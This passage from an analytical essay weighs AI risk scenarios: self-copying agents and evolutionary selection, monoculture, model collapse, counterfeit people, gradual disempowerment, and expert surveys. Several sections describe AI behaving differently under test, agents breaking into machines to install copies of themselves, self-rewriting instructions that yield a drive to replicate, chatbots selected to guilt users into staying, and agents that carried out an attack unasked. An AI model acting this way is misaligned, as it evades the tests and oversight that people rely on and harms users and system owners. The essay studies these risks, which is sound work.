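The arithmetic market also suggests that breeders don't always get what they want. People who bred bulldogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. If tameness and usefulness conflict in AI, buyers who pay for usefulness could end up with less tame systems without noticing.

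### Whether human control over copying will hold

In their July reply to Boudry's commentary in PNAS, Müller and colleagues argue that breeding itself can fail because testers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and such tests can miss a rare but disastrous fault. Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but says it has always been true of breeding, since people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

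An example from farming also supports Müller and colleagues. For centuries, Asian farmers weeded their rice fields by hand, pulling up any barnyard grass they recognised. The plants they missed left seeds, and some barnyard grass now looks very much like young rice. By judging plants on appearance, the farmers had selected for deception. Similarly, if AI developers remove only the bad behaviour that their tests detect, the bad behaviour that remains may be the kind that looks good in tests. The comparison isn't exact, because developers can partly inspect a model's inner workings and can train a new model from scratch.

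Boudry doubts that current models deceive anyone in the biological sense, which he says requires the deceiver to have something to gain. A moth's false eyespots helped its ancestors survive and reproduce, but a chatbot's future copies don't depend on whether its lies succeed. He thinks models produce deceptive text because they learned from human writing. Developers then train them to stop.

Both sides consider unsupervised Darwinian evolution dangerous, and Boudry finds it plausible that some AI is bound to go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases it. The two sides disagree about whether people will keep control over copying in the meantime. Boudry thinks this control is nearly complete and that present methods are not eroding it, while Müller and colleagues think that breeding ever more capable systems itself weakens it.

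Part of the trouble is that control over copying can mean either choosing what gets copied or being able to stop something from spreading. A gardener who chooses which tomatoes to save seed from may still be unable to stop mint from spreading under the fence. Boudry's evidence is mostly about choosing, and he is right that people still choose nearly all the AI systems that get copied, but the danger Müller and colleagues describe comes from copies that nobody chose.

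They cite some new evidence on that point, the 2026 experiment in which agents broke into other machines and installed working models there. They concede that this ability is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but say that it could lead to ecosystem selection. However, researchers had told the agents to copy themselves, and later copies in the chain succeeded less often than the first. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the copies were adapting. A 2022 article, *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book*, sets a stricter test, which requires computers to copy themselves completely without human help and to keep getting better at it. No known system has met the second requirement.

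Rana and Singh propose checking a particular system by asking whether it can start new copies by itself, whether anything it learns persists in those copies, whether it can modify itself, whether something rewards some versions over others, and whether it can reach the outside world. They also want developers to keep a record of each system's ancestry, including its prompts and memories. This seems a better use of effort than arguing whether AI in general is tame, because a company can answer these questions about its own product before releasing it.

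Besides records, Müller and colleagues want full human control over AI reproduction. A press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, says this control has to be "absolute and complete". They argue that partial control can make things worse. If a hospital's antibiotics kill 99% of the bacteria, the survivors are the ones that can best withstand antibiotics. In the same way, a clean-up that removes 99% of the copies of a self-copying program would leave the ones that are hardest to find. If new copies inherited the features that made these hard to find, the next clean-up would remove fewer. An incomplete clean-up would still slow the spread, however, just as doctors still find antibiotics useful despite resistance.

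### Whether parasites spare their hosts

Even if control fails, Boudry doesn't expect the end of the world, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and viruses often become less deadly. He expects a long arms race in which obedient AI helps people hunt down feral AI. A commenter on his essay added that feral dogs still wag their tails, and that feral AI might similarly keep much of its training.

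The standard explanation for milder parasites is that a dead host can't spread them. If a mild strain infects one new host every two days for 20 days, it infects ten. A deadlier strain that infects two hosts a day but kills its host after four days infects only eight, so the mild strain spreads more. But if the deadly strain infects three a day, it infects 12 and spreads more than the mild one. Selection therefore favours mildness only if killing the host sooner prevents more infections than faster spread adds.

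The myxoma virus shows that selection can make a replicator less deadly without making it harmless. Australian authorities released the virus in 1950 to kill rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Milder strains soon replaced the original because the rabbits they infected lived longer and had more time to pass them on. But the most common new strains still killed most of the rabbits they infected.

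Some parasites eliminate their hosts. A fungus that attacks frogs has probably driven dozens of species extinct, partly because it can survive in hardier species while a vulnerable one disappears. An AI replicator would be in a similar position because its hosts are computers rather than people. Destroying computers or their electricity supply would hinder its spread, but harming people would do so only to the extent that people keep both going. At present they do, so a replicator that caused a general collapse would probably die out as well. It could still cause one, because selection favors variants that spread faster now, even if they later destroy what they depend on.

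So Boudry's argument is fairly good against the likelihood of human extinction but much weaker against that of a catastrophe that leaves survivors, such as smallpox, which never came close to wiping out its hosts.

### Between worm and mind

Most replicators in this debate are either simple programs or imaginary superintelligences. Some fall in between, and the evidence for them varies widely.

In the best-documented case from real use, Adele Lopez found chatbot personas spreading on Reddit through posts by the chatbots' users. *Cognition spaces* (2026) offers one way to understand them. Ideas, words and customs have long spread from mind to mind as passive replicators, or *memes*, and language models can now recombine them on a large scale. Such a persona is a meme that needs both a person and a model to spread.

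It isn't clear whether selection shapes these personas. They vary, but heredity looks weak, because only about half of the few seeds that Lopez tried recreated a similar character. Differences in reproduction are the hardest to establish. Some personas must have spread more than others, but luck alone would produce that result. Evidence of selection would require a family tree of the seeds, showing that wordings that brought in more users became more common over time. Without one, the habits of a single model could also explain the personas.

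A *personality self-replicator*, proposed in 2026, is a hypothetical agent that copies its instructions and memories but not the model it runs on. The copy sends its queries to a commercial model or to an open-weight one on another machine. The files might take up only a few kilobytes, so the agent could move almost instantly. It would also have Lamarckian inheritance from the start. If it learned which companies rent out servers without vetting customers, its later copies would know too.

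There is no well-documented case of such an agent surviving on its own, but researchers have demonstrated some of the mechanisms involved. Pilgrim and colleagues showed that a few sentences of instructions can carry a trait from one generation to the next. Rana and Singh cite work on an agent that improved its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. A company could cut such an agent off from a commercial model, but that would not affect one running an open-weight model on a stolen machine.

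The third case is imaginary. In a 2026 article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, Ulrich wrote three stories about software that gains money, affection or legal standing without general intelligence. "Lamarck" is about coding agents that modify themselves. "Remora", named after a fish that attaches itself to sharks, is about companion chatbots that seek resources. "Mycelium" is about trading bots that operate through a type of company governed by software. Ulrich used a method for exploring possible futures, so the stories are examples of what might happen, not evidence that it will.

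The companion chatbot is the most believable of them. Suppose a company runs 1,000 versions and each month gives more servers to those whose users are most likely to renew. A version that makes people feel guilty about leaving will keep more subscribers and so get more servers. After a year, most users might have a chatbot that makes them feel guilty, although no employee asked for one and no chatbot wanted to keep anybody. This is breeder selection by Boudry's definition, since the company set the test. But the company may not know which trait it is breeding for, and its users didn't choose that trait.

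Ulrich suggests limits on how fast software may replicate, a public register of weaknesses in self-modifying code, and safety levels like those for biological laboratories. The replication limits would have had no effect in the chatbot example, where the company itself makes all the copies.

### Whether selection can invent

The scenario of unoriginal spread assumes that the spreading system produces little that is new, which may be true of each copy but not of the population. In 1975, researchers found bacteria living on waste from a nylon factory, digesting chemicals that had not existed before the twentieth century. The species had acquired a new ability without any individual bacterium devising it.

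Software can evolve in a similar way. About 35 years ago the biologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray's first program was 80 instructions long. Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared that had lost the ability to copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying code instead. These parasites could reproduce faster because they were shorter. Hosts then evolved resistance, followed by programs that exploited the parasites, though Ray had written none of these strategies.

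Tierra started with a program that could already copy itself. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with 524,288 programs of 32 random bytes each. In each round, a computer joined pairs of programs and ran the combined code. A program reproduced only if this code happened to write it over the other program in the pair. Each program also belonged to one of 32 groups, and each group had a formula to calculate. Programs that got the right answers joined pairs more often.

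Over a million rounds, programs emerged that could copy themselves and solve the problems. The earliest successful copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, so the number of solved problems fell as they spread. Later ones needed only a few bytes to copy themselves, which left room for calculation. When Cicala and colleagues removed the instruction that made this easy, a more complicated method evolved, though more slowly.

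Mixing between groups was essential. With 5% of pairings drawn from the whole population, programs could adapt solutions to easy problems for use on harder ones. When the groups were completely separate, they solved nothing harder than a straight-line formula. Giving the whole population a single problem didn't make up for the lack of mixing. Similar mixing could matter outside the laboratory, where criminals, hobbyists and companies all modify software and borrow from one another.

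Cicala and colleagues made programs less likely to reproduce if they took a long time over their test. In a minority of runs, programs evolved that used a small difference in their starting conditions to distinguish the test from normal running, and stopped early only when they were being tested. These programs were 32 bytes long and couldn't intend anything. The result bears directly on the dispute about testing because it shows that programs can evolve to behave differently under test without intelligence or human writing to learn from.

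These inventions are modest, since the formulas were simple and people already knew how to calculate them. When the researchers did the copying for comparison, the programs solved more of the harder problems because they could use all 32 bytes for calculation. Breeding may therefore be the better way to get useful inventions, while unsupervised selection mainly produces better ways to spread.

Random mutation would also be far too slow for a replicator that carries a language model. A million rounds at three days each would take more than 8,000 years. But Pilgrim and colleagues drastically changed a population's behaviour with only 25 rounds and 20 agents, because a language model rewrote the prompts. Its rewrites nearly always work, whereas random changes to a sentence nearly always produce nonsense. A replicator that can rewrite its own instructions might therefore adapt in weeks.

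### How a spreading system could acquire an aim

That possibility weakens the distinction between an unoriginal spreading system and a self-directed AGI that reproduces. For example, a self-copying agent might have instructions to collect passwords, and it might rewrite those instructions slightly each time it copies itself. One copy's instructions might happen to say that it should set up a second copy before doing anything else. That copy would leave more descendants, and after enough generations nearly all the agents would have a similar instruction. Some may have lost the instruction to collect passwords, which only took up time.

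Nobody gave these agents a reproductive drive, and the first had none, but later ones have a stable tendency to choose actions that lead to more copies. This tendency is in the text they inherit, while their intelligence comes from whichever model processes that text. If the agents can switch to a better open-weight model whenever somebody publishes one, they could become more capable without evolving further. Once the best open-weight model is an AGI, a population of unoriginal agents that began as a nuisance would become a self-directed AGI that reproduces.

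Boudry's account of goals supports this. He thinks today's models lack real interests because their future copies don't depend on what they do. In the imaginary population, future copies would depend on what the agents do. He would probably reply that interests like an animal's take millions of rounds of selection to form. That may be true of an instinct built up from random mutations, but the agents in this example only need to inherit a sentence, and the model that reads it already has the concept of copying.

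No experiment has tested the whole sequence, and it could fail. The rewriting might damage the instructions more often than it improves them, the underlying model might refuse to follow them, or people might remove the agents before they have been through enough generations. Still, the example suggests that how fast a self-copying program spreads is a poor guide to how much it should worry people. A slow worm that edits its own instructions may need stopping sooner than a fast one that makes exact copies of itself, because the fast one's behavior stays the same and defenders can study it.

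## Imitative systems adopted everywhere

Software can spread without copying itself. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots because they find them useful, and employers and governments buy the same few models for the same reason. Even if these models mostly recombine what people have already written, their wide use could do harm. Institutions that rely on one model could all fail at once, people who think with its help could have less varied ideas, and the public could gradually lose trust in what they read and control over how they are governed.

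### One fault in a thousand hospitals

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use software to set drug doses, and each hospital's software has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. The software fails at an average of ten hospitals per day, whether they use separate programs or share one. If the programs are separate and fail independently, the number of failures on a given day will almost always be between 1 and 20. If all the hospitals share one program, it will fail at all 1,000 on an average of one day in 100 and at none of them on the other days.

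When ten hospitals fail, others can take their patients, but when every hospital fails, the patients have nowhere to go. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so that ten failures on one day do 100 times as much harm as one. The shared program would then do about 90 times as much harm on average as the separate ones. If the harm were proportional to the number of failures, sharing a program would not change the average harm.

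A real case that didn't involve AI occurred in July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. Most computers were working again within about a week, though staff had to repair many by hand.

A crash is at least obvious, whereas slightly wrong advice that every hospital follows could go unnoticed for years.

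### Why a better tool can give worse results

Relying on the same algorithm as everyone else is called *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice that lets one disease destroy every field. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse on average even in normal times, and even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. Accepting the risk of a rare disaster therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions the rest of the time.

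In the model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. In an invented example, one candidate is good and two are equally poor. A firm's own recruiter ranks the good candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%. The algorithm does better, with 60%, 20% and 20%.

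| Who uses the algorithm | Each firm's chance of hiring the good candidate | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 40.6% | 81.3% |
| One firm | 47.5% with the algorithm, 37.5% without | 85% |
| Both firms | 40% | 80% |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both use it, and both do slightly worse than if neither had. When they share a ranking, the firm that hires second has to take the candidate ranked second. Its own recruiter might have noticed a good candidate the other firm had missed.

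The loss in this example is small, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) suggests that this may be typical. It calculates a limit on how much a similar hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The more worrying implication of Kleinberg and Raghavan's result is that competition won't necessarily correct the problem, because every firm has a good reason to buy the popular product.

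### How alike different models are

Buying from different companies protects against shared mistakes less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies, so mistakes may become less varied as models improve.

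These figures show that two models that are both wrong will often agree, so a second opinion from another model is less reassuring than it looks. They don't measure how often two models are wrong at the same time. Part of the agreement may come from the questions, since students who sit the same exam also choose the same wrong answers, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others.

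The same study also used 20 models to simulate a job market with real CVs, in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none.

But monoculture also had advantages. In a version where each firm could hire only one person, a shared model gave the successful applicants more offers to choose from, so they got employers they liked better. Firms did best when they used the newest model from each company, since the extra accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. A single employer would therefore do worse by buying an inferior model just to be different, even if society is more fragile when everyone buys the best one.

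### Whether people run short of different ideas

Variety is also valuable in writing and research, where the best idea may be one that few people would have. In an early experiment, reported in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write a very short story and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. When writers could request up to five ideas, readers rated their stories about 8% higher for novelty than those by unaided writers, and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI were more similar to one another than those written without it.

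In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in the models themselves. They gave 25 leading models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured similarity by using a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, so that texts with similar content score close to 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a page about wealth and self-help.

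These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers would be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original study didn't collect any human answers. They found that between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8, because both answered the same request in a similar style. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so this explains only part of the effect. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they don't claim to have disproved one.

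Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the study's best-known example, in which answers to a request for a metaphor about time seemed to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, which is still very repetitive, but the rest offered many alternatives, including a pickpocket and a glacier. They also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more variety.

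Wenger and Kenett (2025), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that language models' answers to creative tasks were much more similar to one another than people's answers were. So models are probably less varied than people. Users can ask for something unusual, but someone who wants a wedding speech by this evening will probably accept the first decent one.

### Whether AI narrows science

Science depends on people trying different things, so progress on problems such as disease could slow if scientists narrowed their focus. The largest study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026), used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times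 as many citations.

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues mapped papers by subject. A sample of AI papers covered 4.63% less ground than a sample of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another. They call this result "lonely crowds", in which many people work near the same popular result but don't build on each other's work. They fear that scientists could get stuck improving answers to familiar questions instead of asking better ones.

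The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science today with science before AI. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they can hardly have narrowed science as a whole by that much. Most of the methods in these papers were older tools for finding patterns in data, so the study provides only preliminary evidence about chatbots. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused the differences.

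They found that AI research clusters where data is plentiful, which suggests that an AI able to supply missing data could draw research to areas where data is scarce. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to be an example. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) studied what happened after researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions in July 2021. Basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. Early drug development had not yet shown a similar rise.

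Individual AI papers may also be more creative. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, analysed over a million publications and counted a paper as creative if it was both novel and widely cited. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. Researchers who applied existing AI tools mostly combined known ideas in new ways, while those who adapted AI to their own problem more often introduced new concepts.

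Citations are a doubtful measure of usefulness here, since people may cite AI papers partly because AI is fashionable. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) examined 227 million works and called the extra citations to AI papers "unwarranted". It also found that AI research was confined to a few topics and that journals retracted it substantially more often, though not in computer science and some related fields.

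The studies conflict less than they seem to. A thousand papers can each combine ideas in a new way and still, as a group, cover a narrower range of topics than another thousand, just as the stories in Doshi and Hauser's study could be individually better but more alike. The effect on science so far looks modest, and it depends on how people use the tools.

### Models that learn from models

The narrowing could get worse as AI text fills the internet and developers train new models on it. Suppose one text in 1,000 contains a certain rare expression. A random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample that missed the expression would probably never use it, in which case a later model trained only on the first model's output couldn't learn it. This loss of rare material over many rounds of training is called *model collapse*.

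Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated model collapse in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024). They trained a small language model on human text, then trained each new version on the previous version's output. After several rounds, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When they kept 10% of the original human text in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

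In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested what happens if developers add new AI text to the old data instead of replacing it. The models didn't collapse. The reason is easiest to see in a simple statistical model. If each round replaces the old data, the error after *n* rounds is *n* times the error after the first. If the data accumulates, the error is multiplied by only:

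1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

After ten rounds this sum is about 1.55, compared with 10 if the data is replaced, and it never exceeds about 1.64.

If people increasingly write with AI, new human material could become scarce without any model getting noticeably worse. Total collapse is unlikely, because developers keep old human text and a model that produced nonsense would lose customers. But old text doesn't contain new slang, discoveries or the opinions of people born later.

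### Counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called AIs that pass for human online "counterfeit people". In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he describes them as the most dangerous artifacts in history, capable of destroying "human freedom itself". He thought people could lose control of them because, unlike nuclear bombs, they can reproduce. At present people do nearly all the copying, though some chatbot characters spread through their users' posts.

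On his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher of law John Danaher reconstructs Dennett's argument against counterfeit people, though it does not persuade him. In his reconstruction, people naturally trust anything that behaves like a person. As counterfeit people become common, nobody can assume that a caller or commenter is real, and the companies behind the counterfeits can exploit misplaced trust for their own purposes. Some people find it so hard to tell true from false that they stop trying, which harms democracy because it needs informed and active citizens. Dennett therefore wanted governments to outlaw counterfeit people. He also wanted AI output to carry a watermark, like the pattern that protects banknotes from photocopiers, with "horrific penalties" for anyone who disabled it.

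Deliberate manipulation by a company or government is misuse, but counterfeit people could also damage trust without any overall plan. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 video calls, ten of them fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 5% of real callers. It will flag nine fakes and about 50 real customers, so a few fraudsters can cause problems for many honest people.

Danaher thinks the argument may underestimate people. They could find reliable ways to check who is real, and the technology behind counterfeit people could also help them as a tutor or an assistant. He also mentions the objection that democracy needs the consent of the governed but has never required them to be well informed. These are good reasons to doubt that counterfeit people would destroy democracy, although people in a democracy can still become much more suspicious of one another.

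Danaher's main criticism concerns motives. Rulers often punished counterfeiters more to protect their own control of money than to protect public trust. Similarly, Danaher suspects that educated people fear AI partly because it threatens their privileges, and he cites early studies in which less skilled workers gained most from it. He accepts that this might explain why professors worry but can't show that they are wrong, and he expects the companies that own the AI to gain the most. He also doubts that the threat to freedom comes mainly from AI's resemblance to people. A model used to decide who gets a loan can limit people's freedom without seeming human.

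### Losing influence a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, develops the argument about control without assuming a plot or an AI that wants power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, rulers need soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI does these jobs better or more cheaply, each institution has less reason to do what people want.

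Suppose one insurance company replaces most of its staff with AI and cuts its prices. Its rivals have to do the same or go out of business. As wages shrink, the government comes to depend on taxes from AI companies and listens to them more. Voters still have the right to object, but they get their news and much of their advice from AI systems, and officials use AI to write laws that few people can understand. Each step is legal and may be popular. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes reinforce one another and could leave humans permanently unable to influence their future, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody intended it.

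The weakest step in the argument is from people not being needed to people being powerless. Pensioners don't work, but they vote, and governments take great care not to annoy them. Norway's government receives huge sums from oil and still answers to its citizens, while the governments of several other oil states do not. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that the order matters. People have a much better chance of keeping a share of AI's profits and a say in its use if they secure both while they are still needed.

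### Whether these systems are really unoriginal

The description of AI as imitative has become harder to defend. New theorems are better evidence of originality than high scores on mathematics tests, because whoever sets a test usually knows the answers. In *Sharing AI Progress in Mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Even a computer-checked proof doesn't show that a theorem is important or new. But if a few of the manuscripts are correct and new, at least one AI system has produced original work.

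A model that can be original won't necessarily give its users a variety of ideas in everyday use. A model that can prove a new theorem may still write the same cover letter for thousands of applicants, because they all asked for a good letter and most good letters are alike.

Originality wouldn't prevent shared failures. If a model invented a new way to schedule surgery and every hospital adopted it, a hidden flaw would affect them all. The flaw might be harder to find because nobody would have experience with the method. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result doesn't depend on the algorithm being unoriginal, and Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

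Originality could do more to reverse the narrowing of ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes familiar topics easier to study, so scientists stay with them. In these models, only highly capable AI leads them to explore new ones. Go provides some empirical evidence. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed millions of professional moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that humans played better and more novel moves after superhuman Go programs appeared. But a Go player soon finds out whether an unusual move works, which is rarely possible with an unusual idea about schools or taxes.

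An AI original enough to invent vaccines could probably also invent weapons or new ways around security software, so originality would make misuse and a self-directed AGI more dangerous.

### Television, adaptation and second chances

People have worried about sameness before. More than 100 million Americans watched the last episode of the TV series *M\*A\*S\*H* in 1983, and no chatbot has yet given that many people the same answer in one evening. Cable and the internet later gave viewers far more choice. AI could similarly diversify into thousands of models for different tastes.

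However, AI can write people's letters, mark their essays and decide their insurance claims, which television couldn't. Television viewers also knew that millions of others were watching the same thing, whereas a student who asks a chatbot in private may not realise that half the class received the same argument. People adapt more easily when somebody can notice the problem. A teacher who reads all the essays, for example, will see the repetition and can ask for something different.

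Slow harm leaves time to change course only if people keep the skills they would need. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted AI, and in 22.4% of those they examined without it afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may have contributed to the drop. These doctors could presumably recover their skill with practice, but a doctor who had only ever worked with AI would have no earlier skill to recover. Training a specialist takes more than ten years, so a country that let its last experienced generation retire could need decades to rebuild that skill.

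### How any of this could become a catastrophe

A shared failure is the most likely of these harms to kill many people quickly. To do so, it would have to outlast the backups of several essential services, as an AI worm would. This might happen if one model ran the power grid, the hospitals and the payment systems, and nobody could operate them by hand. Even then, the result would probably be a terrible but temporary disaster.

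Loss of variety is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, but it could make one worse, because people with unusual ideas sometimes know what to do when the usual methods fail. If a country's experts had all learned from the same model, they might try the same wrong treatment everywhere during a pandemic.

Gradual disempowerment is the most plausible way for widespread adoption to do permanent damage, because the people affected would lose the power to reverse it. But it is hard to reconcile with the systems being unoriginal. A system that can only imitate will perform badly when a new disease, a new kind of fraud or a new law makes its old examples misleading. Institutions would still need people to solve those problems, and those people could refuse to cooperate. They might be a small minority, so most people could still lose their influence while a few experts and owners kept theirs.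 For nearly everybody to lose it, AI would have to handle new situations about as well as people do, and by then it would be close to an AGI.

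## Direct comparisons and conflicts between remedies

Few people have compared the three scenarios directly. Most surveys of experts cover either the danger of AI as a whole or a longer list of risks that only roughly match the scenarios. The results depend a good deal on how the researchers divided up the risks.

### What surveys have asked

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett came fairly close to a direct comparison in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), though their data are now six years old. In August 2020 they asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause; 75 replied. Three scenarios involved AI with the wrong goals: a single hostile system that takes over the world, many systems accidentally trained to seek influence, and systems that pursue easily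 measured targets instead of what people care about. The other two were a war that AI made worse and deliberate misuse outside such a war.

The median answers for the five scenarios were nearly equal, between 10% and 12.5%, with 20% for "other scenarios". But three of the five scenarios involved AI with the wrong goals, and the median respondent gave those three a total of 50%, so the similar medians don't mean that misuse and wrong goals were tied. Respondents disagreed strongly. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and the median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

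*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer comparison. It describes a *Delphi study* of 24 risks, run in late 2025, in which 272 experts gave anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. Experts estimated the chance that each risk they knew well would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. The table shows their estimates for the risks closest to the three scenarios, first if institutions carry on as they are and then if they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

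| Risk | Closest scenario | Carrying on as now | With cost-effective efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse by many people | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | Misuse by a few people | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Self-directed AGI | About 17% | 9% |
| False information | Imitative models in general use | 13% | 5–10% |

Misuse ranks narrowly first here. The 95% confidence intervals are 15% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12% to 25% for power centralisation, so their order could easily be due to chance. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI with "dangerous capabilities", but it doesn't favour any one scenario because the definition covers harm from criminals, misaligned systems and accidents.

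The study had no separate entry for unoriginal systems that spread. The definitions in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, put self-copying under both dangerous capabilities and AI pursuing its own goals, selection pressures under risks from interacting AI systems, and increasing sameness in culture under the devaluation of human effort. An expert who worried about all of these could not express that concern through a single entry.

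The threshold for a catastrophe also affects the result. A loss of $100 billion is about ten times what the NotPetya worm cost, which is serious but far from extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Their own figures are a guide to which risks could cause a serious disaster soon, so a danger that might arrive in 2040 and last forever would rank low.

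Surveys about extinction have the opposite problem, because they rarely specify how it would happen. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century at roughly 3%, but that figure covers AI as a whole. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in a survey by the research group AI Impacts and later regretted it. He objected that it dwelt on extinction without specifying a mechanism. Grace, who led the research, replied that it's important to know whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. That is a fair defence of the survey, but the answers can't be used to rank the scenarios. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) adds that many AI experts have had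 little exposure to basic AI safety ideas, so a researcher's estimate may reflect general optimism or gloom more than a view about any scenario.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks by type without ranking them. The version of 80,000 Hours' ranking that Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted in January puts power-seeking AI first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third. This seems to put self-directed AGI above both forms of misuse, but 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how much they need more people working on them, which is different from how likely they are. Its third entry also includes pandemics that people engineer without AI.

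80,000 Hours' list of the most pressing problems has changed as AI has advanced. Risks from AI ranked first from 2016, but the organisation's main article on them was about AI with goals at odds with human interests. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that more issues had since become apparent. The order could change again with the number of people working on each problem. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, also by 80,000 Hours, estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, compared with tens on many other risks.

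### Criminals now or an uncontrolled AGI later

Experts who start from present-day abuse of technology tend to put human misuse first. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, collected experts' written predictions about AI in 2040, and a large share of the experts said that AI going rogue was not their first concern. The answers are about three years old and weren't a vote, so the arguments are more useful than the numbers. Howard Rheingold, who writes about online communities, feared that antisocial groups would gain weapons of mass destruction that previously only states could make. The foresight strategist Devin Fidler compared the fear of runaway AI to worrying about an asteroid while a wildfire approaches the house. He also argued that whatever a rogue AI could do, some person would probably try first.

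Fidler's argument, like Varun Chandrasekaran's warning about hackers who use AI, is persuasive about timing, and it is a reason to build defences that would work against both criminals and an AI. But whoever tries first isn't necessarily the most dangerous. Police can arrest a criminal, and he usually wants a working economy to spend his money in. The asteroid comparison is also much less convincing after the Hugging Face attack, which wasn't catastrophic but which the agents carried out without being asked.

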